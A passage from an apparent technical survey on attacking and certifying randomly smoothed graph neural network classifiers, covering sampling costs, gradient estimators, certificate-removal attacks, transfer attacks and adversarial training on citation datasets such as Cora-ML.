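| Add a word to one paper, $p_+ = 0.01$ | about 2,830 | 10,000 | 0.005 |
| Delete a link, $p_- = 0.4$ | 7,981 | 400,000 | 0.001 |

Link deletions are by far the easiest changes to assess. With 10,000 samples, the standard error for an existing link is about 0.01, which is smaller than the error with a million samples for an absent link at $p_+ = 0.001$. Word changes are also manageable, partly because a paper has only a few thousand words to consider.

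Finding damaging links to add is the hard part, and the number of possible links makes it harder. At $p_+ = 0.001$, more than 5,000 harmless links would look damaging by over three standard errors by chance. Suppose the correct class has 70% of the votes and the attacker can add five links. Each link must lower the vote share by four percentage points on average, which requires a slope of about −0.067. At $p_+ = 0.001$, only about ten harmless links would look this damaging by chance, so the attacker could still find good candidates. At $p_+ = 0.00002$, roughly a million would, which is about a quarter of all harmless links.

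Added links are rare in the samples, which makes additions hard to certify and also limits attacks. If the noise only deletes links, the estimator can't measure the effect of additions at all.

A million samples is also far too many for training. Bojchevski and colleagues trained their GNNs for up to 3,000 rounds. With one 25-minute gradient estimate per round, training would take 52 days, and with a 20-step attack in every round, it would take almost three years. Running samples in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. Using 1,000 samples would take much less computation, but at $p_+ = 0.001$ a given new link would appear in only about one of them.

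Pairs of links are even harder to detect. At this rate, two particular new links appear together about once in a million samples, so the attacker can't detect links that affect the prediction only when added together.

### Gradients that accept some bias

Training models with random discrete parts raises the same difficulty. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (Paulus, Maddison and Krause, 2020) notes that the simplest unbiased estimators tend to have high variance. Newer estimators reduce the variance by allowing some bias, running the model several times, or learning a baseline.

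The straight-through estimator gives a biased estimate of the gradient. The attacker samples an ordinary graph of zeros and ones, runs the GNN, and computes the gradient of its output with respect to every link, present or absent. The attacker then treats each sampled bit as if it changed with its probability at a slope of 1. A single run gives a gradient estimate for each of the 3.9 million pairs of papers.

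Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, attribute the bias to the straight-through estimator extrapolating from the gradient at the sampled value, when the correct slope depends on the difference between the outputs with and without the link. For an absent link with $p_+ = 0.001$, the sampled value is 0 in 999 of 1,000 samples. If the output depends on the link as $s - 2s^2$, the true difference is −1, but the straight-through estimate averages 0.996. The estimator therefore brings back the curvature error that the exact vote share doesn't have.

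ReinMax, a newer estimator, averages the gradients at both ends of the flip, which gives exactly −1 in this example, but its estimates have more variance. When Wang and Bui trained a small generative model, the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. The gap would probably be much wider on a sparse graph. The gradient at 1 is available only when the link appears in a sample, so ReinMax weights those rare samples by $1/(2p_+)$. This weight is 500 at $p_+ = 0.001$ and 25,000 at $p_+ = 0.00002$. Wang and Bui tested their own lower-variance estimators on generative models, not on attacks.

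The Gumbel-softmax method replaces each random bit with a random fraction that changes smoothly with the bit's probability. A temperature setting controls how close the fractions are to 0 or 1. A low temperature keeps the bias small but makes the gradient vary more from sample to sample. At a high temperature, the attacker again runs the GNN on fractional links, and every pair of papers gets one, so the sampled graph is no longer sparse.

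*REBAR* (2017) shows how relaxing bits to fractions can give the wrong answer. The task is to choose the probability that a bit $b$ is 1 so as to minimize the average of $(b - t)^2$, for a fixed target $t$ between 0 and 1. The best solution is to always choose whichever of 0 and 1 is closer to $t$. The unbiased estimators all found this solution, but gradients from the relaxed problem led to a random mixture of 0 and 1. A fraction can get closer to $t$ than a real bit can, so the relaxed loss is lowest at values that a real bit can't take. Lowering the temperature was enough to fix this simple problem.

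These methods may still work despite their bias. PRBCD is a strong attack on ordinary GNNs even though its gradients are inaccurate, and an attacker can test the highest-ranked links directly.

### Testing candidates on shared samples

An attacker can insert a link into every sampled graph and count how many votes change, instead of waiting for the noise to produce the link. Using the same samples before and after the insertion removes most of the random variation. For example, if a link turns a correct vote into a wrong one in 5% of the samples and never does the reverse, 190 samples are enough to estimate its effect with a standard error of 0.016. For an absent link at $p_+ = 0.001$, the score-function estimator needs up to a million samples for the same precision.

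The direct test needs separate runs of the GNN for each candidate link. A million runs would be enough to test only about 5,000 links, whereas the score-function estimator covers all 3.9 million at once. But the direct test doesn't get worse as $p_+$ falls, so it has a clear advantage when the noise adds very few links.

To test whole sets of flips, Akhondzadeh and colleagues store noisy versions of the clean graph and redraw only the entries that each candidate attack changes. With 1,000 samples and ten changed links, this takes 10,000 random draws instead of almost eight billion, though the GNN still has to process all 1,000 graphs. The researchers call this shortcut "statistically flawed" and use it only during the search. One problem is that a search tends to favor attacks that happen to work well on the stored samples, so they evaluate the final attack with the normal certification procedure.

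The attacker can also narrow the search to nearby links. For a two-layer GNN that takes plain averages, the only links that can affect the prediction for an average paper are those that touch the paper or one of its six or so neighbors, which is just under 20,000 of the 3.9 million candidates. With smoothing, other links can matter too, because the noise can connect the paper to a distant part of the graph. But at $p_+ = 0.001$, a link between two distant papers can affect at most about 0.2% of the votes, so the attacker loses little by ignoring it.

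Testing only the links that touch the target paper, with 190 samples per link, would still take more than 500,000 runs. That may be acceptable for attacking one paper after training, but not for attacking many papers in every round of training.

### Close votes and unanimous votes

An attacker also needs enough samples to confirm that the vote has changed. If an attack lowers the correct class to 45% of the vote against a single rival, the attacker needs about 540 samples for an even chance of showing, with 99% confidence, that the rival has won. At 49%, the same test takes about 13,500 samples. Pushing the correct class below half isn't always enough on Cora-ML, which has seven classes, because the correct class may still have the most votes.

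Training doesn't require this confirmation, because an attack that narrowly fails still gives the model a harder input to learn from, and a false success only wastes some computation.

Unanimous votes also make the search difficult. If the base classifier gives the same answer on every sample, each comparison of votes is 0 and doesn't show the attacker which change to make. This will happen more often as training makes the classifier more robust. Averaging the network's probabilities instead of its votes helps, because the probabilities can vary even when the votes agree, and the average is also linear in each $q_i$. On images, Salman and colleagues found that attacks on averaged probabilities also worked against the actual vote. They suggest making the probabilities more extreme, and so closer to votes, but expect this to make the search harder.

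### How far the breaking point lies beyond the certificate

Barring sampling error, no attack can succeed within a prediction's certified radii. With $p_+ = 0.01$ and $p_- = 0.6$, for example, a vote share of 90% rules out every attack that deletes up to three words. A successful attack must exceed the certified radii, but the certificate doesn't show by how much.

Real classifiers can be far less fragile than the worst case on which the certificate is based. For example, a base classifier might label a 50-word abstract correctly whenever at least 16 words survive the noise. The correct class gets about 90% of the votes, so the certificate covers three deletions. But the evidence is spread evenly across the words, so an attacker has to delete 12 to change the majority vote.

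Even here, the effect of the first deletion is a poor guide to how many deletions the attacker needs. The first deletion lowers the vote share by about 1.9 percentage points, which suggests that the attacker needs more than 20. Later deletions lower it more, because each one makes it more likely that the number of surviving words is close to the threshold of 16.

This gap also makes attacks hard to evaluate. Lee and colleagues checked every possible attack on a set of black-and-white digits, and found that most predictions left uncertified at two flips were robust. An attack's success rate on the uncertified images would therefore understate how good the attack is, because no attack could succeed on most of them.

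Lee and colleagues' smoothed decision trees are a rare case in which an attacker can find the strongest attack efficiently. The algorithm works upward from the leaves and records the lowest vote share for each number of flips. At every split, it tries all ways of dividing the flips between the two branches, with or without flipping the feature at the split. On the molecule data, the exact minimum vote share for two flips was on average 0.40 higher than the general certificate's bound. One flip was always enough to completely reverse the prediction of an ordinary, unsmoothed tree.

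Neither this algorithm nor an exhaustive check is an option for a GNN on a citation network. If the certificate covers 3 deletions and the best known attack needs 12, the smallest number of deletions that changes the prediction could be anywhere from 4 to 12.

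## How far have attacks on smoothed discrete classifiers come?

Suppose a smoothed classifier uses link noise with $p_+ = 0.001$ and $p_- = 0.4$ and gives a Cora-ML paper the correct subject with 98% of the votes. An attacker may want a different subject to win the vote, which is what Bojchevski and colleagues meant by an adversarial example for a smoothed classifier. An easier goal is to lower the vote share just enough that the paper loses its certificate but keeps its label. Attackers can also use certificates as a guide to the weak points of an ordinary GNN, without attacking a smoothed classifier. Researchers have made clear progress on the last two goals, but there is much less evidence about changing the winning subject.

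### Removing certificates

Akhondzadeh and colleagues adapted EvA, their evolutionary search over sets of flips, to attack certificates. The attacker first finds the vote share a paper needs to stay certified. This threshold depends only on the noise rates and the certified radii, so a single binary search finds it for every paper. At each step, the attacker tries a vote share and calculates the worst-case result after an attack, then raises the share if the result is below one half or lowers it if the result is above. With the noise rates above, certifying a prediction against three deletions requires a vote share of 96.8%.

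The search then runs as before, but scores each candidate set of flips by how many papers remain above the threshold. The attacker estimates the vote shares by reusing stored noisy graphs. Counting votes and comparing them with a threshold gives no useful gradient, but EvA searches without gradients.

Removing a certificate is much easier than changing a label, as the 98% paper shows. At these noise rates, adding a link lowers the vote share by about 0.6 times the difference between the shares in variations without the link and in variations with it. To remove the certificate by bringing the paper below 96.8%, the attacker needs a link that makes a difference of about two percentage points. To push the correct subject below half of the votes with one link, the attacker would need a difference of 80 points.

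Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the attack on Cora-ML against a smoothed GPRGNN that they had adversarially trained with PRBCD. They counted a prediction as certified if it was provably stable under three deletions and no additions. With a budget of 5% of the links, the attack pushed certified accuracy below the accuracy of a model that ignores the graph and reads only the papers' words.

The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that a defender who checks the model on labeled papers therefore wouldn't notice the attack. A drop in the certified ratio could still reveal it if the defender knows the normal ratio. The practical damage depends on what happens to uncertified predictions. If a person reviews each one, for example, the attacker can create a lot of extra work without causing any wrong labels.

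### Why the certificates still hold

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, but the changed graph may have a weaker certificate. If the attacker deletes one link near the 98% paper, the opposing votes grow in the worst case by a factor of 2.5, from 2% to 5%. The remaining 95% is too little to certify three further deletions, but it's enough for two, which require 92%. The original guarantee covered three deletions and the attacker has used one, so the two results agree.

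The attack also went far beyond what the certificates covered, so it wouldn't have contradicted any of the proofs even if it had changed many labels. On the test papers, a 5% budget allows about 76 flips, which can include additions, whereas each certificate covered three deletions.

The unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the labels were hard to change, because the search didn't optimize for changing them. Once a paper's vote share falls below 96.8%, lowering it further doesn't improve a candidate's score. The search therefore uses its flips on papers that are still just above the threshold, rather than on pushing any paper from 96% down to 50%.

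The choice of model may also matter. When Gosch and colleagues trained a GPRGNN with PRBCD, its predictions came to depend mostly on each paper's own words. If the same was true of the model in this test, changing links in the graph would rarely change its predictions, with or without smoothing. A smoothed GCN might have lost accuracy under the same attack.

In principle, the same search could target the labels directly, scoring candidates by the smoothed classifier's accuracy or by the average vote share of the correct subject, which also responds to small improvements. We can't tell from the experiment on certificates how well this would work. In the abstract of their 2026 conference version, Akhondzadeh and colleagues still describe the attack as making certificates less effective and don't mention changing smoothed predictions.

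### Using certificates to choose targets

Certificates can also help attackers target classifiers that aren't smoothed. In *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, Wang, Pang and Dong (2023) use certificates to direct an attack's budget toward nodes that are easier to attack.

They smooth the target GNN by flipping every possible link with a probability of 0.001, and estimate how many flips each node's prediction can withstand. They call this number $K(u)$ the node's certified perturbation size. An existing attack, such as PGD on the relaxed graph, then runs on the ordinary GNN with each node's loss multiplied by the weight

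$$w(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{a K(u)}}$$

With $a = 1$, the value used in the main tests, a node with a size of 0 has a weight of 0.5 and one with a size of 3 has a weight of 0.05. Raising the first node's loss therefore helps the attack about ten times as much as raising the second's by the same amount. The attacker updates the sizes every ten steps as the graph changes.

The table shows a GCN's accuracy after PGD with cross-entropy changed 20% of the links. BlogCatalog is a social network of bloggers.

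| Weights | Cora | Citeseer | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 63% | 51% |
| Random | 75% | 66% | 55% |
| Based on number of links | 70% | 61% | 50% |
| Based on certified size | 66% | 60% | 46% |

The weights made the attack three to five points stronger. On Citeseer, a simple count of each node's links, which takes less computation, achieved two of the three points. Wang and colleagues also used the weights to improve two poisoning attacks and a PGD attack with a different loss. Their comparison doesn't include the tanh margin, which already reduces wasted flips, so it's unclear how much the weights would add to PRBCD.

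The certified sizes are also doubtful as certificates. With a flip probability of 0.001, certifying even one flip requires a vote share of 99.95%, because the noise produces any particular change in only one of 1,000 variations. Wang and colleagues used 200 samples at 90% confidence, which can establish a share of at most 98.9%, even if the vote is unanimous. By that calculation, every node should have a size of 0 and the same weight, but their plots show sizes that vary between nodes. Either the experiments used other settings, or the sizes are rough robustness scores without a valid proof.

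An attacker doesn't need a valid proof, though, because a node whose label often changes under light noise is probably a good target even without one. Wang and colleagues found that the attack worked well with few samples and became slightly weaker when they required higher confidence.

### Transferring attacks from ordinary models

Reusing flips from an attack on ordinary GNNs is a way to test a smoothed classifier that takes little compute. *AuditVotes*, which repairs noisy graphs before classifying them, includes a test with two such attacks, Nettack and the integrated-gradients method IG-attack. The test used noise rates of $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.3$ and 1,000 samples. The table shows accuracy on 30 target papers before the attack and after up to five changed links per target.

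| Dataset and attack | Ordinary GCN | Smoothing alone | Smoothing with denoising (SimAug) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, Nettack | 78.9% → 12.7% | 16.7% → 16.7% | 83.3% → 83.3% |
| Citeseer, IG-attack | 78.9% → 31.1% | 16.7% → 16.7% | 83.3% → 83.3% |
| PubMed, Nettack | 79.3% → 16.7% | Out of memory | 86.7% → 86.7% |
| Cora-ML, IG-attack | 98.9% → 40.0% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 96.7% → 93.3% |

The introduction to *AuditVotes* reports the 83.3% for Cora-ML, but the detailed results show that it is for Citeseer. With only 30 target papers, each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so the drop on Cora-ML comes from a single target paper.

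These attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of the ordinary GCN and barely affected that of the denoised one. But constant accuracy doesn't always mean a model is robust. With smoothing alone, accuracy on Citeseer also stayed constant, but at one in six, about the level of guessing.

The tests probably make the denoised model look more robust than it is, because neither attack was designed for it. Attacks on GNNs usually add links between papers on different subjects. Such papers tend to share few words, and the denoiser removes links between papers with dissimilar words, so many of the added links may never reach the GNN. An attacker who knew about the denoiser would add misleading links between papers similar enough for the links to survive it. The attacker would also judge each flip by its effect on the vote over noisy graphs, since a link that changes the GNN's prediction on the clean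 graph may have little effect when hundreds of random links are also present.

Attacks transfer well between similar models. Wang and colleagues computed flips on a GCN and applied them to SGC, a simplified version of the same network. With a 15% budget, their four attacks lowered SGC's accuracy to between 66% and 76%, compared with 63% to 73% for the GCN. Heavy noise and a denoiser change the GNN's input much more than this simplification does, so attacks could transfer far less well to a smoothed model.

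Some of the robustness in the table could still be real, and certificates could show how much. At these noise rates, a target with a vote share of 99.4% is safe from every attack that adds five links. A unanimous vote among 1,000 samples is enough to establish that share at 99% confidence. The other targets need a stronger attack, but the attack results don't show which targets these are. On Citeseer, *AuditVotes* certified about 71% of papers as correct and stable under 20 additions, so much of the 83.3% may be genuine. However, those certification tests used more deletion noise and a different set of papers.

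### Attacking the vote directly

The clearest examples of direct attacks on smoothed discrete classifiers come from text. Huang and colleagues, whose method randomly deletes words, ran several common text attacks on their smoothed models. They used 200 texts from each dataset and allowed the attacker 3,000 queries and two hours. Each query returned the smoothed classifier's prediction, so the attacker could see how a change affected the vote, not just the base model's output on one text.

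This kind of attack needs no gradient but takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues estimated each prediction from 100 noisy copies, because using as many as for certification would have taken too long. Even so, 3,000 queries require 300,000 runs of the language model for a single text, compared with 5,000 runs to predict and certify it.

With so few copies, the attacker can estimate the vote only roughly. If the true share is 90%, the estimate has a standard error of three percentage points, so it is hard to notice when replacing a word lowers the correct class's share by one point. Some apparent successes could also be luck. If there are two classes and the correct one has 55% of the true vote, it would still lose in about 13% of samples of 100 copies. An attacker who tries thousands of changes will see many such samples, and should confirm any success with fresh noise before counting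 it.

Delattre and colleagues ran a more targeted attack on a safety filter that takes text and an image together. The attack used gradients to push the smoothed probability itself in the wrong direction, much as SmoothAdv does for images. It never changed the filter's decision, even with budgets somewhat larger than the certified ones. But the test covered only 20 examples, and the filter blocks a pair unless almost every noisy variation is classified as safe, which makes it much harder to fool than an ordinary majority vote. Their other experiment, on census data, measured certificates and didn't include an attack.

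Neither approach is easy to apply to links. An attacker can try deleting or replacing each word of a 200-word text in turn, whereas Cora-ML has 3.9 million possible new links and every noisy copy is a whole graph. Malware detectors with binary features are closer to text in this respect, but Grosse and colleagues attacked ordinary networks, not smoothed ones.

### Training on the attacks

None of these groups reports training a smoothed discrete classifier on adversarial examples found against that classifier. Huang and colleagues and *AuditVotes* trained their base models on random noise. Gosch and colleagues trained on adversarial attacks, but chose the flips to fool the base classifier on a single graph, so they in effect trained on transferred attacks. These may not be the attacks that damage the smoothed classifier's vote most.

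Two of the attacks described above have been used to train ordinary GNNs, with modest results. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran EvA on the training graph at every step, with a budget of 20% of the links, and updated the model on the attacked graph. The resulting models were more robust to other attacks as well, but the researchers describe the improvement as not significant.

Wang and colleagues retrained a GCN on a Cora graph that their certificate-guided attack had changed. With a 15% budget, accuracy under attack rose from 73% to 76% for one version of the attack and from 71% to 73% for the other. Accuracy on the clean graph fell from 84% to 73% and 72%, respectively. Because the retrained models were at least as accurate on attacked graphs as on the clean one, they had probably adapted to the particular graph they were retrained on rather than learned to resist attacks in general.

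EvA's attack on certificates could supply training examples for a smoothed classifier even though it doesn't change any labels. A changed graph that lowers the correct subject's vote share from 98% to 96% is harder for the model, and learning to handle it might restore the certificate. But the amount of computation is an obstacle, because EvA normally evaluates about 512,000 candidates per attack. With 1,000 noisy graphs for each candidate, a single attack would process 512 million graphs. Reusing stored noise doesn't reduce that number, and adversarial training would repeat the attack after each weight update.
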